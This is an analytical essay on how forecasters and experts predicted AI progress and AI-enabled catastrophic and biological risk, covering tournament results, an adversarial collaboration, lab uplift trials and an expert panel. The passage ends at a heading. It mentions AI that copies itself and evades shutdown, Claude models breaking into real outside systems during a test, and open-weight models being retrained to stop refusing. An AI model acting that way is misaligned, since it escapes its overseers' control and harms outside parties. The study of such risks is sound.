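By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Those 38 concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results and singles out four AI outcomes. Three were scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts).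 The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
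| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

In 2022, the superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. AI reached gold in 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

Green technology progressed more slowly than both superforecasters and experts expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, so they underestimated AI by less and overestimated green technology by more.

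Across questions in their own fields, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public but did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. An outside observer who started with even odds on which group better understood the speed of AI progress should move to about 79% for the experts. The three language tests also favour the experts, but they should count for less than three independent results would, because a general advance in language models raises all the scores together.

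### Does a good forecasting record show whose fears to trust?

The evidence on speed does not carry over to risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as inaccurate ones.

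One reason may be that the accuracy score covered every subject. A participant who foresaw the Olympiad result but expected cheap hydrogen could get a middling score. With only 38 questions, luck also affects the ranking, which would hide any weak relationship.

The most worried participants did not make extreme forecasts for the near future. If two people make similar predictions for 2024 but different ones for 2100, the events of 2024 cannot show which of them is right. They disagree about what very capable machines will do, and a machine that solves Olympiad problems provides little evidence about that.

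Superforecasters did not have the better record on these questions, so we can't use their record to dismiss the experts' 3%. The superforecasters' larger error on AI is a good reason to distrust their timelines, but it doesn't show that their 0.38% was too low. It is a reason to distrust that risk estimate only to the extent that the estimate depended on those timelines.

Reciprocal scoring provides weak evidence in the other direction. The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, and 0.24% among the top five AI experts. The evidence is weak because predicting what other people think is different from predicting what will happen. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another, perhaps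 because they are a small community whose members talk a lot.

### What an earlier date would have justified

Without new risk estimates, nobody can tell whether the superforecasters became more worried after 2025 or decided, like some of Tetlock's political experts, that they had been wrong only about timing. But their earlier answers suggest how much a change in timeline alone should have affected their risk estimates.

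After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly as that would. The superforecasters who answered had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Given AGI by 2070, they put the risk of human extinction at 1%. AI experts' estimates rose from 2% to 6%.

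On these figures, a typical superforecaster who took the Olympiad result as proof that AGI was coming by 2070 should have more than quadrupled their estimate. The new estimate would still have been only half the experts' estimate before they assumed any date for AGI. An expert who drew the same conclusion would have gone up to 6%. Both would have updated correctly, but the gap between them would have grown from about 1.8 percentage points to 5.

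This calculation treats group medians as if they belonged to one person. The assumption also covers any date up to 2070, so someone who had come to expect AGI by 2030 might reasonably have estimated a risk above 1%. The institute later began asking a panel for both dates and risks each year, which is a better way to learn how the two are related.

The next batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

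### Twenty-two people and the events that would change their minds

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would settle their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

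Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI took part in the sequel. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended or approved many of the worried participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and met in pairs by video every two weeks. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

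The sceptics and the worried group continued to disagree about the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments had little to do with the fall. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were beginning to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six gave the political response as their reason. One of these cut their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown of AI research now seemed more likely. People who already expected capable AI may have been less surprised by the model than by the reaction to it. In their case, the prospect of new precautions changed the risk estimate,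 rather than the reverse.

To find out what else might change minds, the participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for "cruxes", near-term events that would change someone's estimate of the long-term risk. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it occurred. The organisers used these answers to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event did not occur, since a consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

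The table gives the medians for some of the events. Each row lists the chance of the event, then the risk of catastrophe if it happens and if it doesn't. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not be consistent with each other the way one person's would be.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance | Risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
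| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
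| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 32% / 23% | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

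Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the events by how much each person could expect to learn from them, which depends on how likely the event is and how much it would change the person's forecast. For each side, the most informative event was a change of mind among people like themselves. The worried participants would be greatly reassured if AI safety researchers became less worried, though the median sceptic would not react. The sceptics expected to learn most from a change of mind among superforecasters. The organisers think participants treated such changes as indirect evidence that something important had probably happened, because they trusted these people's judgement.

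Individual participants often had a more informative question than the one that best suited their group. For a worried participant who put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, a typical best question was as informative as asking about an event with a 20% chance of happening that would lower the estimate to about 6% if it happened and raise it to about 30% if it didn't. For a sceptic who put the chance at 1%, the equivalent event, also with a 20% chance, would raise the estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. In both groups, a typical best question was only 5 to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would occur.

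Most sceptics started much lower than 1%, which limits how much they could expect their estimates to change. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, by the same reasoning as Carlsmith's rule about doubling.

### The gap closes if AI disappoints

The finding about self-copying AI would reduce disagreement most. Participants had in mind METR, then called ARC Evals, as the tester; it assesses whether advanced models could be dangerous. The organisers illustrate the effect with a sceptic and a worried participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

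Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers made the finding by 2030, Blake's estimate would rise only to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they did not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the organisers combined into 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the organisers' logarithmic measure, answering the question would remove 5.35% of this pair's disagreement.

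Nearly all of the expected agreement therefore comes from the possibility that the worrying ability fails to appear. This pair would disagree more if progress were surprisingly fast and less if it were surprisingly slow. Blake's estimate on this question would change unusually little for a sceptic. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but even that is a small change in percentage points compared with a typical change on the worried side.

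The worried participants interpreted the finding differently. One would raise a 35% estimate by ten percentage points because the finding would mean shorter timelines. Another would be a little less worried because testers would have caught the problem by 2030. A third expected the finding to shorten timelines but also to make a good political response more likely, and could not say which effect was larger.

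Participants disagreed even more about very rapid economic growth. The worried group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. If this happened, ten of the 22 participants would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four would not change their estimate. Those who would worry less argued that such fast growth would mean AI was under control. Participants who had underestimated AI's economic effects could therefore revise their risk estimates in either direction.

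A breakthrough in mathematics mattered much less to their estimates. The organisers asked whether AI would be responsible for solving, by 2030, the Collatz conjecture, a remaining problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the worried group 10%. By the organisers' measure, the typical sceptic would learn nothing from such a result, and for the worried group it ranked near the middle of the list. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% with the result and 0.10% without it. The worried group's median was 20% with it and 24% without it, but with 11 people making ten-minute forecasts, a difference that small may mean nothing. Even a striking result in mathematics that came earlier than expected should therefore barely change the dispute about risk.

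### Which events have happened

One event on the organisers' list has partly happened. In this event, a developer tries to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been given a hacking exercise and told it was simulated, so it is debatable whether they acted on their own initiative. The event also requires an attempt to disable or destroy the system. It was one of the more informative events for sceptics, who gave it a 5% chance and would raise their risk estimate from 0.12% to 0.20% if it occurred.

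As of early December 2026, no two of the named powers had declared war on each other, and governments had not agreed to an enforced pause in AI development. Neither METR nor a similar group appears to have concluded that AI has all three abilities in the self-copying question. Several other events depend on polls or expert panels that the organisers planned for 2030, so they cannot have happened yet.

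People may not react to an event as they said they would. Before the project ended, some of the worried participants had already changed their estimates in response to political news that fell far short of new law. Yet when the organisers asked about the United States adopting at least four of a list of 12 AI policies, the worried group's median risk was 20% if it did and 23% if it did not. Estimates also depended on how long participants had to think. When they had about ten minutes to consider a pair of AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first, the worried group's median risk if these occurred was 37%. When the organisers asked again and allowed about an hour, it was 17%.

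### A disagreement about centuries

If near-term events explain so little of the gap, the two sides must disagree about something further in the future. They agreed that powerful AI was probably coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before wide adoption. They also doubted that machines would develop goals that led them to kill everyone, or that killing everyone would be feasible.

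The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in wellbeing. The worried group gave a 40% chance that at least one would occur, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the worried group gave a 35% chance of this happening before 2100, while the sceptics gave 7.6% and expected most of the danger later.

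Many sceptics' low estimates for this century therefore depend on timing. One said that his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later. Such a sceptic has good reason to react if the steps he expected to be slow happen quickly, for example if there were evidence that AI was gaining physical abilities or taking over institutions decades early. Proofs and Olympiad medals do not concern those steps.

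The rest of the dispute was about what counts as evidence. Sceptics thought that humanity would die out only if a long series of things went wrong, and they distrusted untested theoretical arguments. The worried participants thought that surviving alongside something more intelligent would itself require many things to go right, and they saw little use in historical averages when nothing comparable had happened before.

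Neither the sceptics' view of the evidence nor the worried participants' view settles which precautions to take. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that, before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, and the median worried participant gave 32%. One sceptic wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of such an event was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high".

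## Two studies of biological risk, with a surprise in each direction

The 22 people in the 2023 collaboration said in advance how certain events would change their estimates of risk, but few of those events have happened. Researchers who study whether AI could help someone cause an epidemic have been able to check forecasts sooner. In one survey, experts estimated how much the risk would rise if an AI matched the best virologists on a difficult test, and a model did so within months. In another, forecasters predicted how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, and it helped much less than they expected.

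The Forecasting Research Institute ran both surveys. The experts who answered the questions about the virology test had a fast surprise. They had earlier judged how well certain precautions would work, but nobody appears to have asked them for new estimates afterward. The forecasters who predicted the laboratory results had a slow surprise, and most of them gave new estimates of the risk, though not of any precaution.

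### A test result that most experts expected after 2030

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, conducted between December 2024 and February 2025. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts then estimated, for each of 13 abilities, what the risk would be if tests found that ability in AI in early 2026.

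One of these abilities was a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test. The nonprofit SecureBio designed this test to measure the practical knowledge that virologists gain in the lab, by asking how to fix failed experiments. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out every true one. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except an AI model or a colleague.

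In the survey's scenario, an AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on this test. The median expert estimated that the risk would then be 1.5%, five times the original figure. Several of the other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most experts expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected the virology result after 2030, according to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. But when the institute and SecureBio compared teams of virologists with o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, o3 already matched the best team. It also did better than 94% of individual expert virologists, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The typical forecast was therefore more than five years too late. A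 second ability on the list, giving strong long-form answers to questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

The experts' answers about risk and timing are reasonably consistent. By Carlsmith's rule, someone whose estimate would rise fivefold after an event should give that event at most a 20% chance. If an expert thought there was a 10% chance that AI would match the best team by early 2026, her 0.3% estimate would be the weighted average of 1.5% if it did and about 0.17% if it didn't. Since most experts didn't expect AI to reach this level until after 2030, their 0.3% mostly reflected the risk if it had not yet done so.

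An expert who stayed consistent with her earlier answers should therefore have raised her estimate to about 1.5% on hearing about o3. She might have gone higher, because the result came about a year earlier than in the scenario, which left AI more time to improve before 2028. The institute's accounts of the study describe no second round with these experts, so we don't know whether they changed their estimates.

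They could have had good reasons for a smaller increase. Someone who imagines an AI beating virologists at their own work may picture a model that is useful in a laboratory in many other ways, then discover that a model can pass the test without being so useful. Jasper Götting, who worked on the test at SecureBio, told Transformer that o3's score at first shocked his team. He came to suspect that people call some knowledge "tacit", meaning learnable only through practice, because they need years of experience to hold so many scattered facts in mind. A model can hold those facts without that experience. If he is right, a high score shows that a model has absorbed a lot of practical advice, but not that a beginner could follow it.

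Anyone who did not want to update could also use that argument as an excuse. Tetlock's political experts often decided after the fact that an event had not really tested their theory. To tell a real lesson about the test from an excuse, researchers would have had to ask the experts beforehand what else they expected to be true of a model that passed it.

### How much the experts thought safeguards would help

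The experts estimated the effect of precautions in a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% when the experts assumed two sets of safeguards. First, AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Second, the major economies would legally require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and look for suspicious requests. The experts estimated that these safeguards would also bring the risk close to its original level in a milder scenario, in which AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts to make the virus.

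If we treat these medians as one person's views, AI added 0.95 percentage points to the risk and the safeguards removed 0.85 points, almost nine-tenths of the increase. The epidemic in question kills at least 100,000 people, so a 0.85-point reduction would save at least 850 lives a year on average, a large benefit from measures that would not slow AI development.

The requirement to keep models closed is easy to miss, because the institute's summary of its main findings mentions only the protection against jailbreaking and the screening of DNA orders. But the protection against jailbreaking depends on keeping models closed. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a company keeps the weights to itself, users can reach the model only through the company's servers, where the company can block dangerous requests and correct weaknesses later. Once the company publishes the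 weights, anyone can run a copy privately and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that open models are improving rapidly and that people can adapt them "outside any regulatory regime".

The 0.4% figure therefore applies to a world without open frontier models. Because it covers all the measures together, we can't tell from it how much of the benefit would remain if a capable open model were available. Screening might still stop an attacker who had one, because he would still need the physical materials.

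Actual safeguards have also been weaker than the ones the experts imagined. Zhang and colleagues gave beginners in biology several models from 2025, and 89.6% of them reported little difficulty getting information that could be useful for harm. Safeguards have improved since then. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version of OpenAI's model with the full public safeguards refused one set of harmful requests throughout the assessment. An early version rarely refused them when the separate filters that OpenAI runs around the model were off, which OpenAI corrected after SecureBio reported it. A company loses control of such filters when it publishes a model's weights.

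In early 2026, when o3 had been available for most of a year, Transformer found that the United States still had no legal requirement to screen DNA orders. President Biden had ordered federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but President Trump rescinded the order before that rule took effect. The deadline for a replacement had passed without one, and two senators had just introduced a bill.

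All these figures are estimates of how well a precaution would work, but an expert can expect a measure to work and still oppose it. For example, closed models are harder for outside scientists to study and adapt, and some experts may think this drawback outweighs the safety benefit. The institute's summaries do not report whether the experts wanted governments to adopt the measures.

Transformer's interviews address that question more directly. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said that most of what should be done about biological risk has "nothing to do with AI". Steph Batalis of Georgetown University agreed that the basic gaps in biological defence are the best place to spend money. Manheim also suggested leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of AI training data, and suspected that the loss to research would be worth it. Apart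 from that last suggestion, someone could support these measures whatever their AI timeline. Screening makes an attack harder with or without AI, so an expert who favoured it in 2024 didn't need to change her mind after o3, though she might have wanted it sooner.

### A trial in which AI barely helped beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured what people could do with AI models in a real laboratory, rather than how well the models scored on tests. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their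 usual safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain the results.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many of them completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The trial was meant to test whether AI helps beginners with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

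Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares their predictions with what happened. The table also shows the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

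| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial organisers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

If 27% of the AI group had succeeded, as forecast, about 21 of the 77 people would have completed the tasks. Only four did, which is far too few to attribute to chance. The forecast for the other group was more accurate. At 12%, about nine of the 76 people would have succeeded. Five did, a difference that chance could easily produce.

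The trial provides much less information about the ratio between the groups' success rates. With four successes in one group and five in the other, the AI group's true success rate could be anywhere from about a quarter of the other group's to 2.6 times as high. The forecasters' medians of 27% and 12% imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that range. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

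Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

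Superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately and virologists least accurately, though the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. The virologists came closer than the superforecasters on how much AI would help. Their medians imply that it would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double the rate. The estimate was an increase by a factor of 1.4. The virologists may have greatly overestimated beginners' success while having a fair idea of what a chatbot could add.

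### How the forecasters changed their risk estimates

In the first round, the forecasters also estimated the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Parry and colleagues defined this as an accidental or deliberate release that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200.

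Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the results of the trial and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This change is modest, given that the forecasters had expected beginners with AI to succeed five times as often as they did. But much of the risk does not depend on beginners with AI. The definition includes laboratory accidents, and most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about trained attackers than about novices. A forecaster who shared that view had little reason to change their estimate because of a trial of undergraduates. The question was also about 2028, three years after the release of most of the models in the trial.

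We cannot be sure that the trial caused even this change. The forecasters saw one another's predictions as well as the results, and no comparison group saw only one of the two. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately provide a rough check, since they had the least reason to be surprised. Six of them (40%) lowered their estimates, as did 20 of the other 50 (also 40%). If surprise at the trial had been the main cause, the accurate forecasters should have lowered their estimates less often. This is weak evidence, because the group was small and even they may have expected AI to help more than it did. However, the forecasters' estimates were much closer together in the second round, as we would expect if they had adjusted them towards one another's.

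Parry and colleagues do not report asking about precautions, so it is unknown whether the 26 people who lowered their estimates also came to think strict safeguards were unnecessary. AI companies adopted precautions without waiting for firm evidence either way. Around the time the trial's results appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with its stricter biological protections, while admitting that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

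### Promised and measured updates

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models. If AI had a fivefold effect, with 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeding, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%.

These answers are forecasters' predictions of how they would update, while the fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is a measured update. We can roughly compare the two by how far each result differs from the forecast. In the actual trial, the AI group succeeded about a fifth as often as the median forecaster expected, and the median risk estimate fell by a third. After learning this, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. They said a result of 25%, about three and a half times their forecast,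 would more than double the risk. The predicted rise is therefore larger than the measured fall, although the result would miss the forecast by a slightly smaller factor.

People may exaggerate how much they will change their minds, because an imagined result has no small samples or awkward limitations to make them doubt it. Or the difference may be reasonable. However badly beginners do with AI, the risk from accidents, governments and trained scientists remains, so an estimate has much less room to fall than to rise. The only way to find out which explanation is right is to see how forecasters respond to a real result of that kind. The same doubt applies to other conditional forecasts, including those of global catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

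For the virology test, we have only the experts' statement that they would raise their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. The forecasts from the novice trial aren't a fair test of whether experts did so, because the two surveys differed too much. Active Site first contacted the institute about its trial in August 2025, so the trial's forecasters gave their starting estimate after o3 had matched the best virologists. If experts in general had updated as promised, this group might have started near 1.5%. They started at 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' estimate before o3.

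| | Survey on the virology test | Survey on the novice trial |
|---|---|---|
| **People behind the medians** | 46 experts in biology or biosecurity | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists |
| **Harm in 2028** | Human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people | Human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage |
| **Event to imagine** | AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test | Beginners with AI succeed five times as often as those without |
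| **Starting estimate** | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| **Estimate if the event happens** | 1.5% | 0.7% |

When individual answers vary by a factor of 200, two small groups can easily have different medians by chance, or the same median despite real differences of opinion. The definition of harm does not explain the low figure, since the novice-trial survey also counted economic damage, which should have made its number slightly higher. The passage of time might explain it, because several AI companies added safeguards to their models during 2025. A person could have accepted that AI was now as good as the best virologists and still thought the safeguards had removed most of the danger.

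We also can't conclude from 1.5% and 0.7% that experts find a test score more alarming than a laboratory trial, because the people who gave these numbers answered different questions and nobody asked one group about both events. The matching 0.3% is a good reason to follow up with the 46 original experts, but it does not show that they ignored the news about o3.

Nobody can say which group's estimates are closer to the truth, either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with computer security, where experts can draw on decades of recorded attacks. Sophisticated modern biological attacks are so rare that experts have to reason almost entirely about events that have never happened. A forecaster may therefore never learn whether 0.3% was the right starting estimate, even if she learns that she misjudged a test or a trial.

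### Better models and a second look at the trial

The novice trial was a slow surprise about models from mid-2025, and later work is relevant to how long we should rely on its result. Zhang and colleagues tested beginners on biology problems that they could solve at a computer, using several of the same models. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them.

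There were two popular explanations for the laboratory result: beginners lacked hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply, or the models' advice was not good enough. A forecaster who blamed the lack of skill could reasonably lower her risk estimate for years, while one who blamed the advice should have lowered it only until better models arrived.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Their analysis, a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, focused on the DNA assembly task. Part of this task required no manual skill, only choosing the right materials from a set and a method suited to those materials. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) completed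 the task, so poor manual skill appeared to be the main obstacle.

The notebooks show that many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%. That figure may be too high, because people who made the right choices may also have been more skilled at the bench. But more than half of the failures that had looked like a lack of skill began with a wrong choice, often after bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

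Their findings give the 26 forecasters who lowered their estimates a reason to reconsider. The evidence that beginners lack manual skill, one possible reason for lowering them, is now weaker. Forecasters who lowered their estimates because the models gave poor advice should check how much the models have improved since 2025.

Tests from 2026 gave mixed results on that question. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. One of OpenAI's models also wrote instructions that a robot in a real laboratory followed to assemble DNA. If robots can do more of this work, a beginner's lack of manual skill will matter less.

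Models do worse when the tasks are more like a scientist's normal work. *LABBench2* (2026) made an older set of biology questions more realistic, for example by asking for written answers instead of multiple choice, and the models' accuracy fell by 26% to 46%. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked what experiment to run next. Their test, *LabBench*, comes from the company Gamow Labs and is unrelated to *LABBench2*. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 40% of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but had not used it. A beginner would be unlikely to know which hint to give. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026, it found the model highly capable in biology but saw no sudden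 jump over earlier models.

All of these tests leave out most of what an attacker would have to do. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far such measurements fall short of estimating real-world danger. Even the novice trial supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that advanced models could do.

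Repeating the trial with current models would be the best way to learn more about both the danger and the forecasters. The forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, which would be very slow improvement by the standards of most AI tests. If 25% succeeded, progress would have been faster than they expected, and anyone could check whether their median rose to 0.7%, as they had said it would. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still describing trials with more advanced models as future work.

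## A panel of experts questioned in 2025 and again in 2026

The forecasters who predicted the novice trial gave new risk estimates three months later, after seeing a single result. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), another Forecasting Research Institute project, follows a larger group over three years of AI news. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, its members came to expect slightly more impact from AI by 2040. They later estimated the risk of catastrophe if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid, so we can calculate roughly how much a change in their timelines should change their risk estimates.

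### Who is on the panel

The panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and many wrote out their reasons.

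In the first three surveys, the four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical about AI than people who work in the industry. But individuals disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

The institute runs a survey, or wave, roughly once a month, usually on a new subject. Early waves covered AI's use in science and its social effects, and later ones covered AI research, geopolitics, the economy and robotics. Wave 8, in April and May 2026, was about timelines, Wave 9 was about risks, and Wave 10, which closed on 7 July, was about benefits. Because the subjects change, most of these questions have been asked only once.

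The exception is a question about AI's impact by 2040, which the institute asked in Wave 1 and again in Wave 8. Unlike the surveys of AI researchers, LEAP asked the same people both times, so its organisers can measure how much each person's answer changed. This comparison covers 264 experts and superforecasters, about two-thirds of the number on the original panel. The others may have changed their views differently.

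### A small rise in expected impact

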